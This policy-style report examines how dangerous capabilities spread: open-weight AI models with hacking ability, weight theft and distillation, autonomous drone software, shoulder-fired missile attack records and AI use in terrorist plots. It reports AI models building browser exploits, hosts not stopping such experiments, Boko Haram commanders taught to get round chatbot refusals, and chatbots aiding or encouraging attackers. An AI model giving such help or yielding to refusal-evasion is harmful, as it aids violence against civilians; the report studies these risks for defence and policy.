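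Skill is a more plausible obstacle. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 preparing and running its attacks on the Firefox browser with GLM-5.3, although each attack then cost about $1,000. But people can share a working setup, so later users may avoid much of that expense.

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best closed models from a year or less earlier. If the same lag held for hacking, an ability that first appeared in April 2026 would reach home computers by about April 2027. But the finding is based on general tests, and small models may do worse on long attacks.

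Prices have also fallen. RAND (2024), a study of how to protect model weights, estimated that running a leading model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, or under $500 for the 100 million tokens that AISI's network attack allows per attempt. At the developers' listed prices, an attempt in 2026 cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed Opus models.

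Prices like these are available because companies host open models for customers, who then need no hardware of their own. One host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues, so an attack that used 100 million would be less than 0.00025 per cent of its daily traffic. Hosts can inspect requests and close accounts, but none of those that Epoch AI used stopped its experiments. A group that runs the model on its own server has no host to monitor it. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects criminals with private models to supervise teams of hacking agents through each stage of a break-in.

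Chips are therefore a much weaker control than a missile's battery, which fits only certain weapons and lasts for minutes. A chip works for years and runs any model that fits in its memory, and users can rent one from another country. Renting out chips is also what cloud companies do for business, whereas armies have little reason to sell missile batteries to strangers. Governments could still require cloud companies to identify large customers. That might hinder someone who wants to run thousands of attacks at once, but it would not stop a group that needs one server for a day.

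### Stolen weights

A closed model can also spread if someone steals its weights. A RAND study, based partly on interviews with 32 experts from government, security companies and AI developers, explains why the weights are an attractive target. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million in computing, but a thief with the weights would need only the model's architecture (the plan of how the network's parts connect) and enough computing to run it. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights and might be worked out from them.

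By early 2024 at least one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked permanently. Meta's language model appeared online in March 2023, and the head of Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024. Both companies now publish models openly, so these cases provide little evidence of how well the most secretive developers guard their files.

RAND sorted attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the best-resourced states, and described five matching levels of security. It saw one advantage for the defender in the sheer size of the weights, which makes copying easier to notice. Kimi K3's file shows how this could work. A company that limited outgoing traffic from its weight store to 10 megabits a second would stretch the theft of such a file to two weeks:

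1.56 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁷ bits per second ≈ 1.25 million seconds, or 14 days

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so the owner can't discover the theft by taking inventory, as with missiles, and can detect it only through monitoring. A state that stole weights would probably keep them to itself, because publishing them would also give them to its rivals.

The shrinking lag between open and closed models changes who has reason to steal a closed one. If open models are four months behind, a criminal group that steals a closed model gets its abilities four months early. Most groups can wait that long, though a government in a hurry might not want to. Theft also gives the thief everything the model can do, including abilities that the host's filters block customers from using.

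### Distillation

A rival can distill a closed model without a break-in by collecting its answers as a customer. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Fable's best outputs to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder's report of the accusation gives no evidence, such as account records. Customers could use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before Moonshot launched Kimi K3, because the Commerce Department's order had interrupted the service. That makes large-scale copying from Fable 5 harder to explain but doesn't rule it out.

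The Decoder suggests that distillation would explain Kimi K3's uneven results. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming and few attacks. A model trained on it could do well on general tests and badly on ExploitBench, as Kimi K3 did. The same pattern would appear if Moonshot had put less effort into hacking. If The Decoder is right, a host's filters also prevent rivals from training on answers to the blocked requests.

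That benefit may not last long. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 stated that models distilled without permission do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking ability of GLM-5.1. GLM-5.3 is further evidence for his view. Z.ai attributes its gains to more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. For hacking tasks, a test program can often check whether the attack worked and assign the reward automatically. A developer can therefore train this ability even when it cannot copy it from another model.

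### What defenders can do in a few months

AISI calls the lag preparation time, because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers have similar models. Trusted organisations, for example, used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 appeared, according to Fasano and colleagues. But a flaw stays dangerous until someone has written a fix and users have installed it.

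Suppose an open model arrives 120 days after a closed one. If a software supplier gets access to the closed model after 30 days and needs 45 more to find and fix a flaw, its customers have 45 days left to install the update. A hospital that takes 60 days would be exposed for the last 15. Developers could give defenders more time by granting them access before the public launch, since the published lags are measured from that date.

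For some attacks, a head start of months makes little difference. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the time between when a fix is published in Firefox's code and when users receive the update. The published fix can reveal the flaw. GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The researchers allowed 48 hours for each attack, and the fastest took 12. The model failed against Chrome despite a similar total budget of about $100,000.

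The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it on 27 October. The useful measure for this kind of attack is the number of days between publishing a fix and installing it. Both browsers now update weekly, which is still slower than the attacks in the experiment. Developers could keep a fix private until the update is ready to ship.

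Defenders can also use open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that small security teams and volunteer software projects should have such tools, not only the few organisations that closed developers select. Access to these tools helps a team that can act on what the model finds. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, points out that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital can't.

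The lag helps defenders least where they can't fix the target with an update. Some hospital equipment and industrial controllers stay in use for decades and rarely receive new software. In biology, the defence might be a vaccine, and even the unusually fast Covid-19 programmes took most of a year. A four-month lag would end long before the defence was ready, so developers and governments would have to start preparing before any model, open or closed, had the dangerous ability.

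## Battlefield evidence on the spread of autonomous weapon software

The software that guides a small drone onto a tank needs a camera and a computer smaller than a bar of soap, whereas Kimi K3 needs two servers full of specialised chips. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes the Ukrainian army's models as having millions of weights, which makes them about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. A shortage of chips would therefore not explain why an armed group lacked this software. The American export rule of January 2025 would not have covered these models either, because its threshold was 10²⁶ operations.

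### Four layers of software

People call very different machines "autonomous". *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper from the Washington research centre CSIS, draws on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and manufacturers and finds that Ukrainians often use the word for anything unmanned. The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon much more narrowly, as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Four layers of software are worth separating because they have spread to different degrees.

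Flight control and navigation software keeps a drone level and steers it along a route. ArduPilot, a free program that hobbyists began nearly 20 years ago, does this for many kinds of vehicle, and consumer drones come with similar software. Such software runs on a cheap circuit board and usually relies on satellite positioning. Where jamming blocks satellite signals, a drone can compare what its camera sees with stored maps, but this requires a more capable computer.

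Recognition software labels objects in the camera image, such as a lorry or a gun. Researchers have published general-purpose recognition networks that developers can retrain on their own pictures. According to CSIS, Ukrainian systems could once recognise targets from 300 metres and can now do so from about a kilometre in combat.

Target-following software steers a drone for the last stretch of flight, after a person has picked the target. Companies sell it as an add-on module, and one Ukrainian firm, The Fourth Law, charges $50 to $100. The simplest versions only follow a patch of the image that stands out from its background, without identifying what it is. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* points out that narrow tasks like this need little processing power.

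With target selection, the software also decides what to attack. Once a drone can recognise and follow a target, the main remaining difference is whether a person has to confirm the choice.

| Layer | Who has it | Extra hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Flight control and navigation | Anyone: published free and sold in consumer drones | Little; a camera and computer if satellites are jammed |
| Recognition | General networks are public; states hold the best military training data | Camera and small computer |
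| Following a chosen target | Commercial vendors and both armies in Ukraine | Camera and cheap computer |
| Selecting a target | State forces, in a few documented cases | Camera and a stronger small computer |

### Hit rates and production in Ukraine

Most attacks with small piloted drones fail. Operators told CSIS that 10 to 15 per cent of missions succeed, and 30 to 50 per cent for highly skilled pilots. Jammers often protect the target itself, so the pilot loses the link just when he needs it most. Target-following software lets him lock on from beyond the jammer's range and leave the rest to the drone. CSIS puts the success rate at around 70 to 80 per cent with the software and 10 to 20 per cent without it. Taking the middle of each range, the average number of drones needed for one hit is:

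1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 6.7 without the software

1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.3 with it

This roughly fits CSIS's statement that a unit can now use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. But CSIS also writes that the software makes success three to four times more likely, while the midpoints of its ranges imply five times. The figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not from a trial, and pilots may save the modules for large targets and good weather. A hit also means striking any part of a tank or trench, which may not destroy it.

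The software less than doubles the success rate of a pilot who already succeeds 40 per cent of the time, so it helps beginners most. Learning to use the autonomous functions takes between half an hour and a day. That could matter a great deal to armed groups, because lack of training has helped keep some of them from using portable missiles well. Experienced pilots benefit too. One told Reuters that he could not have hit what appeared to be a tank 20 kilometres away without the software (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025).

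Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-assisted drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate by the CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar that the army wanted half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million, to have such guidance. It is unclear how close the army came to that target. The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones* later cited officials who said that dozens of modules were in circulation, some fitted to thousands of drones. That is fast growth, but the total still seems well short of a million.

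The Molniya, Russia's most widely used example, is a plywood-and-foam attack drone that volunteers and civilian engineers designed in garage workshops. The state then paid for mass production. Bondar (2026) writes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that every mass-produced version now has basic target-following software. In September 2025, Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets, a more sophisticated attack drone. A Molniya costs about $300 to $5,000 and a Lancet around $50,000, so the Molniyas cost at most $11 million in total and the Lancets about $20 million. The launch figures don't show how many of either drone hit a target.

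Manufacturers' claims about autonomy need checking. A Lancet operator has described an AI feature that takes over in the final approach, and the drone's Russian maker published film of a Lancet striking a fast Ukrainian naval drone. Ukrainian specialists who studied the film told CSIS that the flight path looked as if a person was steering. Another Russian company, Kronshtadt, has advertised coordinated swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no evidence that anyone has used them in combat.

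### Has any drone selected its own target?

In early 2025 CSIS concluded that full autonomy had not reached the battlefield. A year later Bondar thought Russia had probably used it in a drone called the V2U. The best evidence is that V2Us Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of outside communication, but still carried a computer able to run recognition software. Those recovered that June and July had mobile-network modems, through which an operator could have sent commands.

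Bondar also cites a May 2025 report that seven V2Us left their planned route, circled over a group of vehicles and civilians, and attacked. This is weaker evidence, because the drones recovered in the following two months still had modems, so operators may have directed the change of plan.

A later case is better documented. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation based on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. They concluded that operators directed the drone at first and its own targeting system then took over. Walla's *שליחות AI קטלנית* (2026), an Israeli news report, adds that the drone's small Nvidia computer had been trained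 to recognise gas tanks.

Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that investigators could tell this much partly because the Russians had left the recognition software unencrypted. If investigators had been unable to read the software, the missing radio would have shown only that nobody was steering the drone at the end, and it might have been flying to coordinates that someone loaded before launch.

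These are still exceptions. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (September 2026), McAuliffe wrote that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, though she considered hundreds or thousands of them plausible within a few years. UNN's Ukrainian report *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, from the same month, also found that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

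### The strikes on Russian air bases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked bombers at air bases deep inside Russia. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) cites Ukrainian intelligence figures that the SBU used 117 drones and damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft. American officials estimated about half as many aircraft. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) found damage at four bases and reported that a strike on a fifth failed because the munitions exploded on the way.

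404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reported that the drones ran ArduPilot. The evidence for this is good. The SBU's footage shows the software in use, according to *Ukraine used open source software to carry out its drone strikes*, and two of ArduPilot's creators publicly recognised it. Chris Anderson wrote that he had launched the project from his basement 18 years earlier. The footage doesn't establish that all 117 drones used ArduPilot.

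It also does not show that software selected the aircraft. ArduPilot is a flight-control program, and the drones were a type that a pilot flies using a camera feed. The SBU said that AI took over some drones when they lost their signal, but nobody has independently confirmed this.

The software was probably the easiest part of the operation to obtain. The drones could fly little more than 10 kilometres, according to NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute. Lorry drivers who didn't know what they were carrying therefore took them to within 5 to 10 kilometres of the bases. The SBU said it had spent more than a year preparing. Any armed group could have downloaded ArduPilot during the previous 15 years, but none is known to have carried out an attack on this scale.

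### What armed groups fly

Many armed groups now have attack drones. In most documented cases, a person flies the drone throughout or the drone follows a stored route to fixed coordinates. There seems to be no public proof that any group outside state control has used recognition or target-selection software in an attack.

| Where | Documented drones | Autonomy in evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sahel | Commercial quadcopters that drop explosives; piloted attack drones | None |
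| Sudan (Rapid Support Forces) | Quadcopters and long-range attack drones | Stored routes |
| Yemen (Houthis) | Long-range attack drones, many of Iranian design | Stored routes |
| Lebanon (Hezbollah) | Reconnaissance and attack drones, many of Iranian design | Stored routes |
| Myanmar | Adapted commercial and home-built drones | Probably stored routes on longer flights |
| Mexico and Colombia | Adapted commercial drones; piloted attack drones | None |

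In Mali and Burkina Faso, the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM has dropped explosives from commercial drones since 2023. In Myanmar, opponents of the military government adapted farm and hobby drones and built their own from parts. In April 2024 they sent drones against the capital, 29 by their own count. Mexico's defence ministry counted five criminal drone attacks in 2020 and 260 in the first eight months of 2023. Colombian guerrillas began using drones in large numbers in 2024.

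The groups that can strike farthest are backed by foreign governments. A Houthi drone hit Tel Aviv in July 2024 after flying roughly 2,000 kilometres. A drone needs good navigation to fly that far, but it doesn't have to recognise anything if its target is a fixed point. The same is probably true of the long-range drones that struck Port Sudan in May 2025. The Sudanese army blamed the Rapid Support Forces for those attacks.

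The best-known claim of autonomous weapon use outside Ukraine concerns Libya. UN investigators wrote in 2021 that forces allied to the Tripoli government had used the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which they described as programmed to attack without a data link. The investigators didn't show that any particular drone had selected a target this way. In any case, the alleged users were fighting for a recognised government against an armed group.

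The lack of proof that armed groups have used autonomous weapon software is weak evidence that they haven't. The Zaporizhzhia finding required wreckage, specialists and readable code, and few people could do that work in northern Mali. Some consumer drones can follow a moving person or car for filming, so some groups already own a form of target-following software. A video of an attack rarely shows whether they used it.

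Armed groups may also have had little need for autonomous software. Ukrainian and Russian drones must get through dense jamming, while many of the police forces and armies that fight cartels or insurgents have few jammers. A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable can't be jammed and needs no special software, though the cable adds weight and shortens the drone's range. If governments buy more jammers, armed groups will have more reason to want autonomy.

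### How the technology reached them

Supply by state sponsors is the route most like the spread of portable missiles. Iran has supplied the Houthis and Hezbollah with drones, parts and training, as it has supplied them with missiles. The United Arab Emirates denies reports that it armed the Rapid Support Forces.

Sponsors could also pass on what they learn from Ukraine. Iran gave Russia the Shahed-136 attack drone and helped Russia build it, and Russia has since added better navigation and, in some cases, recognition software. Bondar cites reports from 2026 that Iran had used Russian-built versions against the Emirates. If the drones Iran gets from Russia include the improved software, Iran's clients could be the first armed groups to get it, but there is no public evidence that this has happened.

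A group can buy a drone, motors and a flight controller from ordinary shops, but nobody sells missile seekers to hobbyists. For published code, the group doesn't even need a seller. It can download the same autopilot as the SBU and get help from public forums.

Fighters take skills from one war to another. Thousands of Colombians have fought for Ukraine, and in 2025 Ukrainian investigators reportedly looked into whether members of Latin American criminal groups had volunteered in order to learn to fly attack drones. Some Tuareg rebels in Mali reportedly trained with Ukrainian help, although Ukraine denied supplying them with drones. These reports concern piloting. It would be more worrying if engineers who can fit the guidance software to new drones moved between wars, but there is less evidence of that.

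Captured drones are another possible source of autonomous weapon software. Anyone who recovers a drone with unencrypted software may be able to copy and share its model without a factory, which they would need to copy a missile. The Zaporizhzhia model would probably be of limited use elsewhere because it was trained for one kind of target, but a model captured later might be more general.

### Where governments could intervene

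Restricting components looks difficult. Bondar used a database kept by Ukrainian military intelligence to examine 705 parts that could support AI, all from recovered Russian drones. More than half came from companies based in the United States, including 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory. Some may have been used only for ordinary flight control, but Russia was obtaining them in quantity despite sanctions. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone is not sold in Russia but is available on resale markets. An armed group that needs 50 of these computers would have less trouble getting them than an army that needs 50,000.

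A ban can also encourage local production. China stopped selling key drone parts to Ukraine, which is one reason Ukrainian companies developed their own. A small group such as a cartel would find that harder, so restrictions may delay it more than they delayed Ukraine.

Explosives are a better control point in countries at peace, where the law already restricts them and police watch for thefts. A drone with a recognition model can't do much damage without explosives. Controlling them offers little protection in Mali, Sudan or Myanmar, because groups there already have mortar bombs and grenades.

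In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue for controlling training data. They say that only the data sets AI systems apart, and that a government could not restrict the hardware or code without also restricting ordinary computing. Ukraine's defence ministry has put something like this into practice. Its staff and volunteers labelled a large collection of battlefield footage, and vetted companies can train models on selected parts of it inside a protected system without taking the footage away.

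Controls on access protect the best data but don't stop others from training software without it. The Ukrainian company ZIR trained its software on open-source data, and CSIS reports that the software recognises infantry, cars, artillery and tanks. Gupta and Reddie describe Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for recognising radars and missile launchers on American and allied warships. Controlled data may matter more for keeping a model up to date than for building it, since armies keep changing their camouflage and decoys.

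Skilled engineers are scarcer than pilots. Fitting ZIR's module to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month, because each type needs manual adjustment. Governments can't license everyone who can do this work, but they can ask their veterans and defence companies to report approaches from criminal groups.

Vendors may be the most practical place to start, because they choose their customers. Some now have a reputation to protect, such as Perennial Autonomy, a company founded by former Google chief Eric Schmidt that The Insider's *General AI* (2026) calls a key player on the Ukrainian front. Vendors can also build in protection. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian module, requires a PIN before each mission, so a captured drone won't follow targets without it. Encryption makes the software hard to copy, whereas CSIS reports that an enemy can copy drone hardware within weeks. No public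 test shows how long the PIN or the encryption would hold against a skilled attacker. Dozens of modules are also on the market, so a buyer refused by one vendor can try another.

### Export law and the UN talks

In principle, export law already covers much of this software. Khlaaf and colleagues note that American controls on military and dual-use goods also cover software and data, and that some data for AI weapons may already be on the US munitions list. The Wassenaar Arrangement's munitions list also includes software specially designed for military use. A company that sold a guidance module to a cartel would therefore probably break the law in most countries that make such modules.

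Export controls have a gap for civilian software. ArduPilot's developers publish it for anyone to use, so the American exclusion for published software probably covers it. In its code of conduct, the project asks developers not to knowingly support its use in weapons, but the licence lets users apply it to any purpose. A general recognition network is in the same position. Either becomes weapon software only when someone adapts it, often in a country where no exporter is involved.

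No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force, though governments have discussed them since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's members gave a group of experts until the end of 2026 to draft the elements of an agreement. Many states favour banning weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and regulating the rest, but the group works by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia among those opposed. A year later the United States also voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons.

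A new protocol to the convention could legally apply to armed groups. Since a 2001 amendment, the convention has covered civil wars and bound every party to the fighting, at least in states that accepted the change. Getting JNIM to comply would be harder, and a criminal gang may not count as a party to a war. A 2017 Security Council resolution addresses supply more directly. It urges states to keep weapons from terrorists and mentions drones and their components, but leaves enforcement to each government.

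Research on arms control for AI also focuses mainly on states. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, define military AI as systems that national armed forces develop or use, which leaves out armed groups. They also point out that any agreement would be hard to verify. Inspectors once measured neutrons from the warheads of Soviet missiles to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical, but there is no comparable test for AI. A drone that needs permission to attack may be physically identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other after the inspectors leave.

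## Attack records: how often possession has led to use

Armed groups have had portable missiles for more than fifty years but have seldom fired them at civilian aircraft. *MANPADS*, a study from the Bonn research centre BICC by Ashkenazi, Amuzu and colleagues, lists 50 attacks between 1973 and 2007, three of which police stopped before launch. Thirty aircraft crashed and 920 people died. Military aircraft came under attack hundreds of times in the same decades.

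| Period | Attacks on civilian aircraft | Crashes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1979 | 7 | 4 | 136 |
| 1980–1989 | 15 | 12 | 393 |
| 1990–1999 | 21 | 13 | 380 |
| 2000–2007 | 7 | 1 | 11 |

The US State Department's higher total, more than 1,000 deaths since 1970, probably includes later attacks. Other lists contain as few as 29 attacks. Of the 50 attacks in the BICC list, 30 took place in Africa, including 14 in Angola, nearly all of which were attributed to the rebel movement UNITA. Another five took place in Georgia within three months in 1993.

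Several entries are doubtful. The deadliest is the 1983 crash of an Angolan airliner, which killed 130 people. UNITA claimed to have shot it down, but the government blamed a technical fault. In 1986 Nicaraguan government soldiers shot down a cargo plane that was secretly supplying rebels, so not every attacker was a non-state actor. Ashkenazi and colleagues attribute the 1994 attack that killed the presidents of Rwanda and Burundi to a rebel group in their table but to a unit of Rwanda's army in their text.

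### Mombasa and Baghdad

On 28 November 2002, al-Qaeda members fired two SA-7s at an Israeli Boeing 757 leaving Mombasa with 271 people aboard. Both missed, and nobody has publicly established whether the missiles or the men firing them were at fault. The same morning, other attackers drove a car bomb into an Israeli-owned hotel nearby and killed 13 people.

A year later in Baghdad, the older of two missiles hit the left wing of an Airbus A300 cargo plane. The three crew members lost all hydraulic control but steered and landed the plane by varying the engines' thrust. Keeping advanced missiles from armed groups therefore doesn't make a large, undefended aircraft safe, although a single hit is weak evidence of how reliable old missiles are.

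Jets have survived more often than propeller aircraft. Among aircraft in the list that either crashed or landed after an attack, 6 of 11 jets crashed, compared with 21 of 23 propeller aircraft. The true gap may be smaller, because the list gives no engine type for ten other aircraft, seven of which landed, and because a small plane that was damaged in a war zone but landed might never have been recorded.

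### Why so few airliners have come down

Motive and opportunity explain most of the pattern. Only four attacks on the list took place in countries at peace, two in Italy and two in Kenya, and all four targeted Israeli aircraft. Police stopped three, and the fourth was the Mombasa attack. The other attacks happened in or beside wars, where the attackers often had reason to see a government transport or a relief flight as part of the enemy's supply line. Most groups with missiles were fighting an air force and had better uses for them than shooting at airliners. Large airlines also tend to avoid airports in war zones, so a group that wanted to attack one of their planes would usually have to smuggle a missile into another country.

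Export controls can't explain the fall in attacks after the early 1990s. Governments wrote most of the rules after 2002, but 16 of the 21 attacks in the 1990s had happened by the end of 1993. The total fell by 14 between the 1990s and the following period, and Georgia and Angola account for 10 of that drop. Controls may have helped to keep the number low after looters emptied the depots in Iraq and Libya, but the data can't separate that effect from a lack of interest in such attacks.

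The list is even less useful for distinguishing poor skill from faulty missiles. Whether a missile misses or never leaves its tube, the aircraft is undamaged and often nobody notices the attempt. The list contains only two misses, which is implausibly few given how many duds Syrian rebels reported. It also names the missile in only 11 of the 50 cases, too few to compare old models with new ones.

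Defensive equipment probably explains little of why attacks on airliners are rare, since few airliners carry any. Cruising altitude does put them out of reach for most of a flight. A stronger explanation is that a group that wants to kill civilians can usually do it without a rare weapon that needs training, a working battery and a suitable target. At Mombasa, where the attackers used both missiles and a car bomb, only the car bomb killed anyone.

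### The price of defending airliners

After Mombasa, the US government considered fitting airliners with lasers that jam a missile's heat sensor. Chow and colleagues at RAND, in *Protecting Commercial Aviation Against the Shoulder-Fired Missile Threat* (2005), estimated that equipping 6,800 American airliners would cost $11 billion, plus about $2.1 billion a year to run the systems. They put the economic loss from a successful attack at around $15 billion if it shut down air travel for a week and frightened passengers away afterwards. They advised waiting until the equipment was more reliable.

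The later Homeland Security estimate of $43 billion over 20 years works out at $2.15 billion a year. Setting this against RAND's figure for the loss gives:

$15 billion ÷ $2.15 billion a year ≈ 7 years

The equipment would therefore pay for itself if it prevented one successful attack on an American airliner every seven years. This calculation assumes that the equipment stops every missile, and it counts only money. The United States has had no confirmed attack of this kind. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because economists can only estimate it from other shocks. Ashkenazi and colleagues expect a shoot-down in Europe or the United States to do far more economic damage than one in a poorer country.

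The United States tested the lasers on a few cargo and passenger aircraft but never required airlines to install them. Israel, whose aircraft were the targets of all four attacks outside war zones, paid to protect its airliners. Both decisions are consistent with the attack record. Destroying surplus missiles was also much cheaper than installing lasers, although a laser works even against a missile that nobody knew was missing.

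### AI in real plots

Tech Against Terrorism, the organisation behind the terrorism benchmark, also tracks incidents. According to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention body, the tracker has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an operational assistant. These cases involved at least 11 different tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. The tracker covers mass violence as well as terrorism, so some of the attackers may have had no political aim.

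The total for deaths linked to AI appears to count everyone killed in an attack whose perpetrator had used AI to prepare, whether or not the AI gave him anything he needed. Missile deaths can also be indirect. When guerrillas shot down a Rhodesian airliner in 1978, ten of the 48 people killed reportedly died from gunfire after the crash. But the plane would have landed safely without the missile, and few of the AI cases have such a clear connection.

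The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives and on avoiding the police, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. He was the only person who died. He was also a decorated Special Forces soldier, as GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, points out, so he may have needed little help. In Finland that May, a 16-year-old stabbed three classmates after spending months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot. A knife attack takes little expertise, though the chatbot may have encouraged him or kept him at it.

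The role of AI in the February 2026 school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, is still in dispute. The family of a wounded child has sued OpenAI over what ChatGPT allegedly provided to the attacker. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that British Columbia will also sue, over OpenAI's failure to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT.

Some records contain stronger claims than this evidence supports. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes chatbots as directly facilitating terrorism and "resulting in deaths". This description comes from a summary that the entry labels as AI-generated.

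Counts of cases also go out of date quickly. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow after talking to a chatbot about his plan to kill the Queen. The UK's reviewer of terrorism law, Jonathan Hall, later wrote that he knew of no other case in the world where a chatbot seemed to have talked about planning an attack. By December 2025 GNET (2025) pointed to a growing list of cases. The same month Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, reported a notable rise in AI use, based on their own database of plots.

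Cases could rise even if AI isn't making attacks more likely, because more people, including attackers, now use chatbots and police know to look for the chat logs. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) confirms that people used AI for preliminary research into attacks, but gives no number. Member states reported 45 completed, failed or foiled attacks in 2025, down from 58 the year before. Stabbing was the most common method, with 15 cases, followed by bombing with 11. Six people died, one more than in 2024. These totals show no sign that AI had greatly increased what attackers could do, but they are too small to reveal a modest effect.

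### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed evidence about an organised group comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, interviewed 27 former members of the two main Boko Haram factions. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they described specialist units that managed AI accounts and paid subscriptions, and passed answers to commanders. They said foreign jihadists had provided laptops and taught selected commanders to get round the AI tools' refusals. Between 30 and 50 people attended one training session.

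Former members credited AI with more powerful explosives and with a switch to smaller, better-coordinated attacks. These are recollections, and commanders could have learned the same lessons from their losses. Juelich doesn't measure the improvement or claim that any attack would have been impossible without AI. The groups also used AI to identify captured military hardware and fix faulty weapons. Some rebels have been limited in what they could do with portable missiles because they lacked this knowledge, so even modest help could matter.

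The groups used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which are closed services, and Meta AI and DeepSeek, which use models with published weights. Their accounts and subscriptions suggest that they mostly used hosted versions of the latter two. The Las Vegas attacker also used a closed service. None of these cases clearly involves an attacker running an open-weight model on his own machine.

That doesn't show that private use is rare. A hosted service keeps records that police can ask for, and many of the known cases came to light through these records. Someone who runs a model privately leaves evidence only on his own equipment. The cases are therefore much better evidence of failed safeguards on hosted services than of how often terrorists use open weights.

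### Would terrorists choose a private model?

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) argue in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* that analysts overstate the danger of terrorists using generative AI. Terrorists favour tools that are cheap, simple, reliable and easy to adapt. The Provisional IRA used a parking timer in its bombs. Al-Qaeda spent heavily on chemical and biological weapons without achieving a serious capability. President Obama warned of terrorist cyberattacks in 2009, but nobody has since confidently attributed a destructive one to a terrorist organisation. Attackers turned to knives and vehicles instead. Glazzard and his colleagues accept that AI makes research and propaganda more efficient but see little sign that it gives terrorists new abilities.

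One reply is that an open model may be such a tool, because it is free and adaptable, and no company can see how it is used when someone runs it privately. In September 2025, internet searches led Belgian police to catch two young men who were trying to make explosives. If the men had put the same questions to a model on their own computer, there would have been no searches to find.

This reply is more convincing on secrecy than on simplicity and reliability. The best open models need a server, and even they make mistakes that a novice may not recognise. Extremists also appear to favour hosted services at present. Researchers who monitor their channels told DW that members share the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Extremists could switch to private models if companies block or report more of them, because a private model would then be less trouble than a hosted one.

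Attackers who prefer simple weapons may also use AI, since a chatbot can help someone plan a knife attack. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, worries less about the information a chatbot provides than about it acting as a patient "bomb-making coach". Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, expects AI to feature in many more attacks but doubts that it will make attacks more numerous or more successful. Broekaert and Clarke think AI makes the more likely kinds of attack only moderately worse, but that small gains in efficiency can add up.

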